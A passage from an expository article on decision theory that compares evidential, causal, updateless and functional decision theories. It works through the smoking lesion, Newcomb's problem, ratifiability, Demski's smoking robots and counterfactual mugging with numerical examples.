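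One response is to keep conditioning but not require self-knowledge. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* proposes that agents maximise expected utility conditional on their actual decision situation, even when they are uncertain what it is, and applies this rule to both EDT and CDT. If the lesion works by giving someone a taste for smoking, the rule includes her taste in the calculation whether or not she is sure she has it. But someone who is unsure of her own tastes may also be unsure what the rule recommends.

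*Egan and Agents* keeps EDT's formula but changes the probabilities. Its example, borrowed from Huw Price, is a chocolate lover called Coco. A pre-migraine state causes people both to eat chocolate and to get migraines, and the chocolate itself is harmless. When Coco compares eating with abstaining, he imagines two situations that differ in how likely he is to be in the pre-migraine state, but he knows they don't really differ in this way, because what he eats doesn't affect whether he is in that state. The article proposes that when an agent cares about a feature, can't affect it, and finds that his choice is evidence of it, he should use one made-up probability for it across all his options. By default, this is the average of its probabilities conditional on each option.

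For the lesion the average is about 0.36, which gives −284 for smoking and −294 for abstaining. The average also gives a sensible answer about the button that kills all psychopaths. With the same utilities and conditional probabilities as before, the average chance of being a psychopath is 0.5, so pressing scores −45 and not pressing scores 0. But the agent needs causal beliefs to tell when to apply the repair. The repair also makes two-boxing better by $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, so it won't appeal to anyone who likes EDT for recommending one-boxing.

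### When there is no confounder to hold fixed

Conditioning on the urge made EDT agree with CDT. Vassend argues that this can't always work, using a case with no predictor and no hidden common cause. In this case, your computer usually works but sometimes freezes. You know nothing about repairing computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. You should obviously leave the computer alone, because doing so won't change how it behaves and meddling will probably make it worse.

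Vassend's formal example is a machine with two parts, each of which can be in position 1 or 2. The machine works exactly when the positions match. To put numbers on it, suppose the first part spends half its time in each position and the second follows it 90% of the time, so the machine works 90% of the time. If you force the second part into either position, it no longer follows the first, and the machine works only 50% of the time. Vassend uses a version of CDT that treats forcing the part as an intervention, which sets its position and cuts it off from its usual causes. Going to the cinema instead is not an intervention, so the probability that the machine works stays at 90%.

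We can now try to say the same thing with conditional probabilities:

- P(works | leave alone) = P(works)
- P(works | force position 1) < P(works)
- P(works | force position 2) < P(works)

These can't all be true of someone who thinks she might interfere. Her P(works) is an average of the three conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely she is to take each action, and an average can't equal its largest value if the smaller ones have any weight. If she thinks she is 80% likely to leave the machine alone and 10% likely to force each position, P(works) is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Conditioning on leaving the machine alone then raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.9, although leaving it alone does nothing to the machine. There is no confounder she could condition on to remove this difference.

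EDT still gives the right advice, since 0.9 is more than 0.5, but Vassend objects to how it reaches that advice. If a computer has broken down once every three weeks on average, it seems natural to start with a probability of 2/3 that it will work next week. On EDT, that can't be the agent's prior if she might tinker with the computer and thinks that would make things worse. An evidentialist can reasonably reply that nobody was tinkering during the weeks when the agent collected her data, so the 2/3 estimates P(works | leave alone), which is the number she needs.

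It is harder to say where the other two numbers come from. Vassend points out that if evidentialists may give P(cancer | smoke) whatever value a causal theorist would calculate, the two theories stop disagreeing. In the table of smokers, we got the probabilities by counting people. If nobody has ever interfered with a machine, we have no cases to count, and it is hard to see how we could estimate the effect of interfering without thinking about causes.

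Vassend's proof that the three statements conflict also has a gap. The proof multiplies each inequality by the probability of the action, which keeps the inequality strict only if that probability is above zero. Someone who is certain not to interfere can consistently accept all three statements, as long as she can still assign a probability to the machine's working given that she does interfere. The standard definition of conditional probability doesn't allow that.

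### Calibration

The figures 0.692 and 0.027 can be wrong even if nobody feels an urge. If everyone in the population follows EDT and takes these figures at face value, they all abstain. Their decisions don't affect who has the lesion, so 20% of them have it instead of 2.7%, and they average −168 instead of the −31 they expected. If everyone follows CDT, they all smoke, 20% of them have the lesion, and they average −158.

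The probabilities in a decision problem are calibrated for an agent if they match what actually happens among agents who choose the way it does. The raw smoking statistics are not calibrated for a population in which everyone smokes or for one in which everyone abstains. The probabilities in Newcomb's problem are calibrated in both of the corresponding cases. If everyone one-boxes, a predictor that is 99% accurate fills 99% of the closed boxes, and if everyone two-boxes, it fills 1%, as the agents were told to expect.

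If the correlation between smoking and the lesion held whatever people decided, then only 2.7% of people would have the lesion if everyone abstained, rather than 20%. This is a different problem, much closer to Newcomb's, and abstaining no longer looks silly in it. Alternatively, the lesion might influence even people who follow a decision theory. If it does so through their desires, they may be able to notice. If it makes some people reach for a cigarette involuntarily after they have decided to abstain, the statistics partly reflect those slips, and we can't use them to determine what deciding to abstain is evidence of.

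In an uncalibrated problem, the agent has false beliefs about people like herself, so it seems unfair to blame a decision theory for her bad results. But people often do have such beliefs, and Lewis wanted a theory that they could use too. Following CDT leads to a good choice in the smoking case even when the statistics are misleading, which counts in its favour. However, going wrong when the agent is misinformed is a smaller defect in a theory than going wrong when she knows the facts, and the classic smoking case establishes only the smaller defect.

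### Actions the agent is certain not to take

Calibration can make EDT's calculation impossible. An agent that always smokes, and knows this, assigns probability zero to abstaining. P(cancer | abstain) is then 0/0, which is undefined. Without an expected utility for abstaining, the agent can't use EDT to conclude that smoking is better. Any agent that can predict its own decision faces this problem.

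One remedy is to give every action at least a small chance of happening. Suppose that, one time in a thousand, a random device makes the agent do the opposite of what she decided. Both conditional probabilities are then defined. If she is sure to decide to smoke, the only people like her who abstain are those whose device intervened. The device is unrelated to the lesion, so 20% of them have it, and the expected utility of smoking is 10 higher than that of abstaining.

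The device will sometimes make her do the wrong thing, and one time in a thousand may be far too often in a case like the psychopath button. The device can also change what EDT recommends. Imagine a Newcomb predictor who forecasts what the agent will decide but can't foresee when the device will intervene. If she is sure to decide on one-boxing, the closed box is as likely to be full when the device makes her take both boxes as when she takes one. Two-boxing then has a conditional expected utility $1,000 higher, so EDT recommends it.

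The agent can also stay uncertain without a device by adopting a chicken rule, under which it takes any action it proves it won't take. A comment on Fallenstein's post describes how this can go wrong. The agent can't predict that it will give money to a certain researcher, because it doesn't know whether the rule will take effect, but it does know that the researcher has predicted its choice correctly. Paying is therefore still evidence about the prediction, so the tickle defence fails and the agent seems bound to pay.

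Another remedy, which Vassend adopts following the philosopher Alan Hájek, is to treat P(o | a) as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. The agent then never has to do anything she has decided against. But if she is certain to abstain, her other probabilities don't constrain P(lesion | smoke), because the rule P(lesion and smoke) = P(lesion | smoke) × P(smoke) becomes 0 = 0 for any value she picks. Smoking can score anything from −790, if she picks 1, to 0, if she picks 0. Abstaining scores −168 if 20% of people like her have the lesion. With P(lesion | smoke) at 0.692 she abstains, and since she never smokes, she will never learn from her own experience that the figure is wrong. She needs some other reason to prefer 0.2, and the natural one is that smoking doesn't cause the lesion.

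### Conditioning on the decision, and learning from experience

Jeffrey suggested that an agent should also take her own decision into account. A decision is ratifiable if, given that she has made it, no other action has higher expected utility than the one she decided on. This definition assumes that she could still fail to carry out the decision. In the smoking case, only smoking is ratifiable, because whatever she has decided, her decision already provides the relevant evidence about the lesion, and smoking adds 10 to her utility. For the same reason, only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem if the predictor forecasts decisions.

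Ratifiable decisions can leave people poorer. In an example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, you may take one of three boxes, and a very good predictor has filled two of them according to its forecast:

| | Forecast red | Forecast green | Forecast transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

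If the forecast is certain to be right, green would pay more than red given that you decide on red, and both other options would pay more than green given that you decide on green. Only the transparent box is ratifiable, and it pays £100. EDT recommends red because red pays £120 when correctly forecast, compared with £70 for green and £100 for the transparent box.

Something like ratifiability also appears in machine learning. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn by trial and error when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. A policy can include the probabilities with which the agent chooses. The motivating example is a self-driving car. Driving carefully might look best in an experiment where other drivers can't tell which style the car is using that day, but if they know it is always careful,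 they may cut it off. The agents keep an estimate of the reward that follows each action, mostly take the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's probability π of one-boxing, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. The closed box is full with probability π. With rewards scaled down, the averages are:

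- One-boxing: 10π
- Two-boxing: 10π + 5
- The whole policy: π × 10π + (1 − π) × (10π + 5) = 5 + 5π

The best policy is to always one-box, which earns 10, whereas always two-boxing earns 5. But an agent that one-boxes 99% of the time averages 9.9 when it one-boxes and 14.9 when it two-boxes, so it learns to two-box more often. As it does, the closed box is full less often, and both averages fall.

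Suppose an agent's chance of taking the action with the highest estimate approaches 1, and its estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on. Bell and colleagues proved that if such an agent settles on a policy, the policy must be strongly ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent takes under it has the highest expected reward available, given that policy. Otherwise the agent would eventually learn that another action had a higher expected reward and move away from the policy. In this Newcomb problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box.

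The result requires the agent to keep exploring. If it stops trying some actions, its estimates for them can stay wrong, and the proof guarantees only that the actions it keeps taking are equally good. Any policy of always taking the same action meets this condition, including always one-boxing. The agent with primitive conditional probabilities could go on abstaining for the same reason.

A strongly ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards, and any changes in the agent's circumstances, vary continuously with the policy, but the agent may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which of two cities you will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. Whichever city you lean towards, the other looks safer. If Death knows your probabilities but not how your randomising will turn out, the best policy, and the only strongly ratifiable one, is to choose each city with equal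 probability. An agent that always favours the action with the highest estimate, apart from a shrinking amount of exploration, can't settle on an even mixture, so its policy never settles. In simulations of a similar problem, agents that shift their probabilities more gradually often reached the ratifiable mixture, but there is also a three-action problem in which such agents almost surely never settle.

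These results don't show that learning from experience always favours two-boxing. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem. If the predictor is accurate, one-boxing pays more on average, and an agent that tries both will learn to one-box. They also mention earlier work on agents that learn a value for each policy instead of each action. Those agents usually end up with the policy that has the highest evidential expected utility, which in the version with π is to one-box every time.

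## Choosing an action compared with choosing a plan

Agents that learn by trial and error can behave differently depending on whether they attach values to actions or to whole policies. The same goes for agents that calculate. Under ordinary EDT, the agent waits for an observation e and then takes the action with the highest value of:

V(a | e) = Σ U(o) × P(o | a and e)

Under updateless EDT, the agent looks for the policy with the highest value of:

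W(f) = Σ U(o) × P(o | f)

Here f is a policy, and f(e) is the action it assigns to observation e. The probabilities in W are the agent's prior.

Comparing policies usually takes far more work than comparing actions. An agent with two actions and ten possible observations has 1,024 policies, but if it waits for its observation, it only has to compare two actions. So it is useful to know when waiting gives the same answer as comparing policies.

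### When the two calculations agree

Suppose the agent will make exactly one of several possible observations and then act once. By the ordinary rules of probability, the value of any policy is an average over the observations:

W(f) = Σ P(e | f) × [Σ U(o) × P(o | f and e)]

The outer sum runs over observations and the inner one over outcomes. Two assumptions simplify this:

- The policy doesn't affect how likely each observation is, so P(e | f) = P(e).
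- What follows an observation depends only on what the agent does there, so P(o | f and e) = P(o | f(e) and e).

The inner sum is then V(f(e) | e), and its weight is P(e):

W(f) = Σ P(e) × V(f(e) | e)

Each term contains only one entry of the policy. Changing what the agent would do after one observation leaves every other term alone, so the agent can find the best policy by finding the best action for each observation separately. P(e) is the same whatever the agent does after e, so it has no bearing on which action is best there. What remains is the ordinary EDT calculation. (An observation with probability zero adds nothing to W, so any action will do for it.)

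Here, "affect" and "depend" refer to probabilistic dependence. If a policy is evidence about an observation without causally influencing it, P(e | f) still differs from P(e), and the proof doesn't apply.

For an example where both assumptions hold, take a weather forecast that reads "wet" on 40% of days and "dry" on the rest. Rain follows "wet" with probability 0.8 and "dry" with probability 0.1. Carrying an umbrella costs 1 unit of utility, and a soaking costs 5. After "wet", carrying the umbrella scores −1 and leaving it scores 0.8 × (−5) = −4. After "dry", carrying it still scores −1, but leaving it scores only −0.5. An agent who waits for the forecast therefore takes the umbrella after "wet" and leaves it after "dry". An agent who compares whole policies gets these values:

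| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Always carry | −1 |
| Never carry | 0.4 × (−4) + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −1.9 |
| Carry only after "wet" | 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.7 |
| Carry only after "dry" | 0.4 × (−4) + 0.6 × (−1) = −2.2 |

The first agent was already following the best policy. The weather doesn't depend on her policy, and what happens to her after "wet" doesn't depend on what she would have done after "dry".

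### How they come apart

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case in which the policy does affect the observation. A researcher who is very good at predicting a wealthy trading program can release a computer virus. If the virus activates, the program and the researcher each lose at least $150 million. The program can prevent this by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher doesn't want to risk his own money, so he releases the virus only if he is confident that the program will pay.

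To put numbers on it, suppose he releases the virus against 99% of programs that would pay and, by mistake, against 1% of programs that would refuse. In millions of dollars:

| Policy on seeing the virus | Chance of seeing it | Value after seeing it | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 | −100 | −99 |
| Refuse | 0.01 | −150 | −1.5 |

A program that updates on the virus pays, because −100 is better than −150, while a program that chooses a policy beforehand refuses. With these losses, refusing is the better policy whenever the virus is more than 1.5 times as likely to appear to a program that would pay as to one that would refuse. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure, because what the agent sees depends on what it would do after seeing it.

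The other assumption fails when an outcome depends on what the agent would have done after a different observation. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's reward after one result of a coin toss depends on whether it would have paid after the other.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that chooses policies can always act as if it were updating, because updating is one of the policies it can choose. The best policy therefore has at least as high a value as the updating policy in every problem. This is an advantage for anyone designing an agent in advance. It is less obviously a reason for an agent already looking at the virus to follow the best policy, because W is an average under the prior and includes cases in which the virus never appeared.

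### Wei Dai's two algorithms

The best-known version of updateless choice comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai describes the agent as a program that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. Dai also treats the world as a program, which may run the agent's program one or more times, or run something that predicts it. The agent may be unsure which of many such programs the world is.

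McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states the algorithm formally. On receiving X, the agent scores each possible output:

score(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

E is a complete account of how all the world programs run. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that they would run that way if the agent returned Y on input X. Dai calls the part of the agent that supplies these probabilities its "mathematical intuition".

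The agent's sum includes the worlds in which it doesn't receive X, at their original probabilities. If Y makes no difference to those worlds, they add the same amount to every score. When the forecast reads "wet", carrying the umbrella scores 0.4 × (−1) plus the contribution from dry-forecast days, and leaving it behind scores 0.4 × (−4) plus the same contribution. The agent can therefore ignore the dry-forecast days when comparing the two actions.

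Dai uses an urn example to show that this can reproduce ordinary updating. The urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Drawn balls are not replaced. The agent does best on average by giving the proportion of red balls among those that remain, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 if the first ball was red. Updating gives the same probabilities. The agent's predictions don't influence the draws, and each prediction affects only its own part of the total score, so the agent can choose the best prediction for each history of draws separately.

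Dai had assumed that finding the best output for each input would also produce the best mapping from inputs to outputs. *UDT1.01*, a later account of the theory, quotes him reporting "an apparent counter-example". One copy of an agent receives the number 1 and another receives 2, and each has to choose A or B without communicating. Together they receive $20 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

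For the copy that receives 1, whether A is a good output depends on what the agent does on input 2, and the copy may have no useful information about that. If it thinks A and B are equally likely on input 2, both of its options have an expected value of $10. The other copy faces the same tie. If both break ties alphabetically, both choose A and get nothing. Each copy is equally likely to receive either number whatever the policy, so the problem arises because the result after one number depends on the policy's output for the other.

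In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010), Dai therefore had the agent score whole mappings. The original algorithm became UDT1, short for "updateless decision theory", and the revised one became UDT1.1. In McAllister's notation:

score(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Of the four mappings in the example, two give both copies the same letter and are worth nothing, and the other two are worth $20. The tie between the best mappings is harmless because both copies run the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, so they settle on the same mapping, say A for 1 and B for 2. Each copy looks up its own number only after that. McAllister notes that the calculation doesn't depend on the input, so an agent that remembers the best mapping never has to calculate an expected utility again.

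UDT1 can succeed here if its mathematical intuition already includes the fact that the agent returns B on input 2. A is then the best output on input 1, and the same reasoning works the other way round. But in that case the coordination comes from the intuition rather than the algorithm, and nobody has explained how the intuition would come to include that fact. Dai lists handling uncertainty about mathematics as an open problem for his theory, so a solution that relies on the intuition being right can't show that UDT1 was adequate.

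### Conditioning on a policy or intervening on it

If M(f, E) is the prior probability of E given that the agent has policy f, then UDT1.1 is updateless EDT. But Dai wrote about the "logical consequences" of an output, and many people who use his ideas mean something other than conditional probability. In functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a certain output everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

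*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses diagrams to distinguish these theories. In a causal graph, each node is a variable and each arrow is a direct causal influence. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside and deleting the arrows into it, so its value no longer carries any information about its usual causes. A mechanised graph adds a node for each variable to represent how that variable responds to its causes. The added node for a decision is the agent's policy.

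In a causal graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's policy to its choice and to the predictor's way of predicting, which has an arrow to the prediction. The payoff depends on the choice and the prediction. Conditioning on one-boxing changes the probabilities of the agent's possible policies, and therefore those of the possible predictions. Intervening on the choice removes the arrow from the policy to the choice, so the choice gives no information about the prediction. Intervening on the policy changes both the choice and the prediction.

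| Theory | What the agent supposes when scoring an option | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | It learns its action; it also uses its observations | One-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | It intervenes on its action; it also uses its observations | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | It learns its policy | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | It intervenes on its policy | One-box | Defect |
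| FDT | It intervenes on its policy in a "logical" graph | One-box | Cooperate |

The last column is needed to distinguish FDT from updateless CDT. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against another agent with identical source code. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Conditional on cooperating, the agent expects its twin to cooperate, so its expected utility is 2. Conditional on defecting, it expects its twin to defect, so its expected utility is 1. A causal theorist assigns a fixed probability q to the twin's cooperating, so the expected utility is 2q for cooperating and 2q + 1 for defecting.

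When a CDT agent chooses a policy instead of an action, its effect on its twin still depends on the causal graph. In a physical causal graph, the source code is a common cause of both agents' policies. Intervening on one agent's policy breaks its link to the source code and leaves the twin's policy unchanged. A logical graph represents the agents' shared algorithm as a single node, so intervening on it changes both policies. An updateless EDT agent can use either graph, because its policy is evidence about its twin's policy in both.

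Soares and Fallenstein make a similar point with a variant of the blackmail story in which the researcher obtained the program's original source code before the program could commit itself to anything. The program's later choice of policy therefore cannot causally affect the researcher's prediction, so even updateless CDT recommends paying. Updateless EDT recommends refusing if the program's policy is good evidence about what the researcher predicted from the code.

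### Why the agent has to make both changes

An updateless agent chooses a policy instead of an action, and it does not condition on its observations. MacDermott and colleagues argue that both are needed for the agent to act as it would have committed itself to act.

Switching from actions to policies is not enough if the trading program still conditions on having seen the virus. The values of "pay on seeing the virus" and "refuse on seeing the virus" are then −100 and −150 again. MacDermott and colleagues remark that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a policy while conditioning on the observation differs from choosing an action.

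An updateless agent still uses the forecast, because its policy assigns different actions to "wet" and "dry", but it leaves the forecast out of the probabilities it uses to compare policies. Someone who ignores the forecast entirely and picks a single action faces a 38% chance of rain. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of −1.9 and carrying it has −1, so she always carries it and does worse than the −0.7 she could get by carrying it only when the forecast is "wet".

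In FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares presented it, the agent chooses only its output for the current observation. In this respect FDT resembles UDT1 more than UDT1.1. For simplicity, MacDermott and colleagues treat the FDT agent as choosing its whole policy.

### Is updateless EDT a substitute for FDT?

An agent can learn the probabilities for EDT by watching similar agents and recording their actions and outcomes. For CDT, it could in principle run an experiment that assigns actions at random, as long as no predictor could foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, the experiment would assign policies at random instead. Nobody knows of a comparable procedure for FDT. MacDermott and colleagues say that we can often picture how the world would look if an algorithm gave a different output everywhere, but we have no general method for finding out.

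Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly acknowledge how strange this supposition is. A deterministic procedure can only give the output it does give, so supposing a different output means supposing something impossible. FDT therefore needs a way to calculate probabilities for what would follow from an impossibility.

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. It avoids these difficulties and, as far as they can tell, gives different advice from FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. They note that Dai's theory seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the smoking lesion, even though Dai intended it to be evidential, so they prefer to group it with FDT.

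Updateless EDT still has trouble, as ordinary EDT does, with options that the agent is certain to reject. If a policy is instead very unlikely, the agent may have it only in bizarre circumstances. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to choose badly and will choose well only if cosmic rays damage its hardware. Conditional on choosing well, the agent is damaged and should pay to have itself reset, which makes the good option look worse than it is. The same thing can happen with policies, and evaluating them from the prior doesn't help if the prior already contains the misleading correlation.

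### The smoking robots

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski looks for a problem that requires causal reasoning but avoids the calibration trouble in the original smoking lesion. His variant depends on a correlation of this kind. Half of a population of robots enjoy smoking and gain 10 from it, while the other half don't care for it and lose 1 from the expense if they smoke. A hunter has a list of all the robots that enjoy smoking and destroys every one of them, whether or not it smokes. Being destroyed is worth −100 to every robot.

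The robots know all this, but they don't know which kind they are. Each robot uses its own utility function when it scores its options, but the part that holds its beliefs has no access to that function and can only make inferences from what the robot does. This rules out the tickle defence, since the robot can't notice that it wants to smoke. A robot that enjoys smoking scores the possibilities as follows:

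| | Hunter destroys it | Hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −90 | 10 |
| Abstain | −100 | 0 |

Under CDT, the chance of destruction is 0.5 for both options, so smoking scores −40, abstaining scores −50, and the robot smokes. This seems right because the hunter is coming for it anyway.

Under EDT, the answer depends on what the other robots do. Suppose every robot occasionally acts at random, so that both options always have some probability. If the only smokers were robots that enjoy it, a smoker would almost certainly be destroyed, and abstaining would look much better. If robots smoked only at random, smoking would carry no information, and those that enjoy it would start smoking. Their smoking rate therefore settles somewhere in between. A commenter worked out that, when the two kinds are equally common, the robots that enjoy smoking smoke 1.5 times as often as the others, which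 smoke only by accident. At that rate, 60% of the smokers are on the hunter's list, so smoking scores 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50, the same as abstaining. If the accidental rate is one in a thousand, nearly all the robots that enjoy smoking abstain and are destroyed anyway.

Updateless EDT doesn't help. The robots have made no observation to set aside, so each policy consists of a single action, and W and V give the same scores. One commenter suggested that the robots might choose to become CDT agents with access to their true utility functions. Demski replied that the robots that don't care for smoking don't know this about themselves, so they would expect such a successor to smoke with some probability, which they would see as a drawback.

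Another commenter objected that the same kind of ignorance can also count against CDT. In this version, the hunter and the population are the same, but smoking makes a robot that enjoys it terribly ill afterwards, and the robots no longer mind being destroyed. For a robot that enjoys smoking, smoking is worth 10 if the hunter destroys it before it falls ill and −90 if he doesn't. For the other robots, smoking is always worth −100. Abstaining is worth 0 to every robot. A CDT robot that enjoys smoking gives itself a 0.5 chance of being destroyed, calculates the expected utility of smoking as 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstains. An EDT robot reasons that robots of the other kind would never choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly on the list, and smoking is worth about 10. The robot is in fact on the list, so smoking would have been worth 10 to the CDT robot as well.

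Someone else defended CDT's advice, arguing that a robot that really has no information about its own tastes should abstain. On this view, the EDT robot does well because information about its utility function leaks into its beliefs through its scores. Demski thought a good theory should be able to use that information without treating an action as a way of controlling one's tastes. He sketched a rule like Wedgwood's, under which a robot compares each action with the alternative while holding fixed what the action reveals. But his rule could also recommend abstaining in the objector's example.

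The objector's own diagnosis seems the most useful. When a robot calculates its expected utility, it considers the possibility that it is the other kind of robot, but scores that possibility with its actual utility function. If it used the matching utility function in each case, all the robots would get the same scores and make the same choice, so the choice would reveal nothing about which kind of robot made it. In Demski's original example, smoking would then score 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining −50. Every robot would smoke, and those that get nothing out of it would lose a little utility.

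Demski admits that a robot whose beliefs are isolated from its utility function is badly designed, but he considers it a realistic extrapolation of AI systems and a reasonable model of people who don't know their own values. The example refutes the claim that choosing policies under a prior always removes the need for causal reasoning. It is a weaker argument for CDT, because changing the payoffs makes CDT go wrong for the same reason.

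### Several choices in a row

So far the agent has made one observation and one choice. When it alternates between acting and observing, even ordinary EDT becomes ambiguous. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, identify two ways of extending it. Let h be everything that has happened so far, a the next action, and x the next observation, which brings utility u(x). Both versions define the value of an action by working back from the end:

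value of a after h = Σ P(x | …) × [u(x) + value of continuing after x]

In the action-evidential version, the agent conditions on h and a. In the policy-evidential version, it also conditions on the actions it plans to take later. The agent may adopt only a plan it would still want to follow at each later point, a requirement Everitt and colleagues call time consistency.

CDT has only one natural extension. Everitt and colleagues prove that the next observation has the same probability whether we intervene only on the next action or on later actions too, because an intervention on a later action provides no evidence about anything before it.

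Their example of a disagreement between the two evidential versions involves a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent has a 50% chance of being infected. It can pay 4 units of utility for a doctor who removes the parasite. If it doesn't, being infected will cost it 10. It may also meet a kitten, which is worth 1 to pet. Healthy agents always meet the kitten, and infected ones meet it 20% of the time. Of the agents that meet it, 80% of the infected ones and 20% of the healthy ones pet it. Out of 100 agents that skip the doctor:

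| | No kitten | Pets the kitten | Leaves the kitten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Healthy | 0 | 10 | 40 |

Under both versions, an agent that meets the kitten leaves it alone, because petting it would be bad news. The agent must also decide whether to see the doctor first, which scores −4.

Conditional on skipping the doctor, an action-evidential agent has a 40% chance of meeting no kitten, which means it is infected, and a 60% chance of meeting one. If it meets a kitten, it will leave the kitten alone and have a 2/42 chance of being infected. Skipping the doctor therefore has an expected utility of 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (2/42) × (−10) ≈ −4.3, so the agent pays for the doctor.

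A policy-evidential agent also takes into account that it would leave the kitten alone, which suggests that it is healthy. Everitt and colleagues calculate that it scores skipping the doctor at −110/31, or about −3.5, so it doesn't go. But if a whole population reasoned this way, half would still be infected, and the average score would be −5. A CDT agent would pet any kitten it met. It scores skipping the doctor at −5 + 0.6 = −4.4, so it goes to the doctor too.

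The figure of −3.5 depends on how the model treats agents who meet no kitten. They still take a second action, which has no effect and matches the plan half the time. So when Everitt and colleagues condition on the plan, they keep the 42 agents who met a kitten and left it, but only half of the 40 infected agents who met none. If the second action always matched the plan when no kitten appeared, all 40 would be kept, the score would be about −5.1, and the agent would see the doctor after all.

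This happens because the calculation conditions on the agent's actions matching the plan. An agent that never meets a kitten can't depart from a plan about kittens, so infected agents easily satisfy this condition. We could instead condition on the agent being disposed to leave kittens alone, whether or not it meets one. If 10 of the 50 infected agents and 40 of the 50 healthy ones have this disposition, the chance of infection is 20% and skipping the doctor scores −2. That supports Everitt and colleagues' conclusion about the policy-evidential agent and fits their description of that agent as considering what it would do in situations that may never arise.

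A policy-evidential agent is not updateless, because it still conditions on everything in h. Everitt and colleagues show this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the closed box before choosing. With a 99% accurate predictor, the plan "look, then one-box" has a policy-evidential value of $990,000. But an agent that looked and saw the million would prefer to take both boxes, so the plan isn't time consistent. The best plan the policy-evidential agent would stick to is to avoid looking and then one-box, and the action-evidential agent does the same.

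Everitt and colleagues also ask whether a policy-evidential agent could make rain seem less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rained. They say most such plans wouldn't be time consistent, because the agent would usually prefer to do something else once it was raining. Updateless EDT lacks this safeguard because its agent carries out the plan regardless, so the choice of what to condition on needs care. Suppose the chance of rain is 38%, and a woman sings in the street on 1% of rainy days and keeps quiet on 99% of dry ones. The chance of rain is about 0.6% given only that her behaviour today matches the plan "sing if it rains, otherwise keep quiet", but it is still 38% given that she has adopted the plan for reasons unconnected with the weather.

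## A reward in the branch that did not happen: counterfactual mugging

An agent who updates before acting can miss the best policy if what she gets after one observation depends on what she would have done after another. The best-known example is counterfactual mugging (Nesov 2009). An honest predictor that is never wrong tosses a fair coin, sees it land tails, and asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if she would pay the $100 after tails.

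| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | 10,000 | −100 |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 |

The agent has seen tails. An ordinary EDT calculation conditions on that, which leaves the heads column with probability zero:

- V(pay | tails) = 0 × 10,000 + 1 × (−100) = −100
- V(refuse | tails) = 0

Under the prior, each column has probability 0.5:

- W(pay) = 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = 4,950
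- W(refuse) = 0

So an updating agent refuses and an updateless agent pays. The agent has nothing to decide after heads, so each policy consists of a single action. The two calculations therefore compare the same two options and differ only in the probability of heads.

That probability matters because the payoff after heads depends on the action chosen after tails, whereas the agent with the umbrella could consider each forecast separately. In counterfactual mugging, switching from refusing to paying costs the agent $100 after tails and gains her $10,000 after heads, but once she has updated on tails, she gives the gain no weight.

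Conditioning on her action gives her no reason to pay, because she already knows how the coin landed and paying is not evidence of anything good. In Newcomb's problem, her choice could be evidence about the closed box because she didn't know whether it was full. EDT and CDT therefore agree that she should refuse here. An updateless causal theorist would pay, because the policy she adopts influences the forecast. Counterfactual mugging thus separates theories that update from those that don't, rather than separating conditioning from intervening as Newcomb's problem does.

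If the agent had heard about the game before the toss, she could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if she ever refused to pay. After tails, she would then be choosing between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so even an updating agent would pay. Nesov rules this out by having her first hear of the game after the coin has landed. He also stipulates that the predictor will never return, so she can't be paying for her reputation, and that the coin would land the same way in almost every physically possible world, so she can't be paying on behalf of many copies of herself elsewhere. The calculation also requires her to be sure that the request is real and not part of the predictor's forecast.

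### How good the predictor and the odds must be

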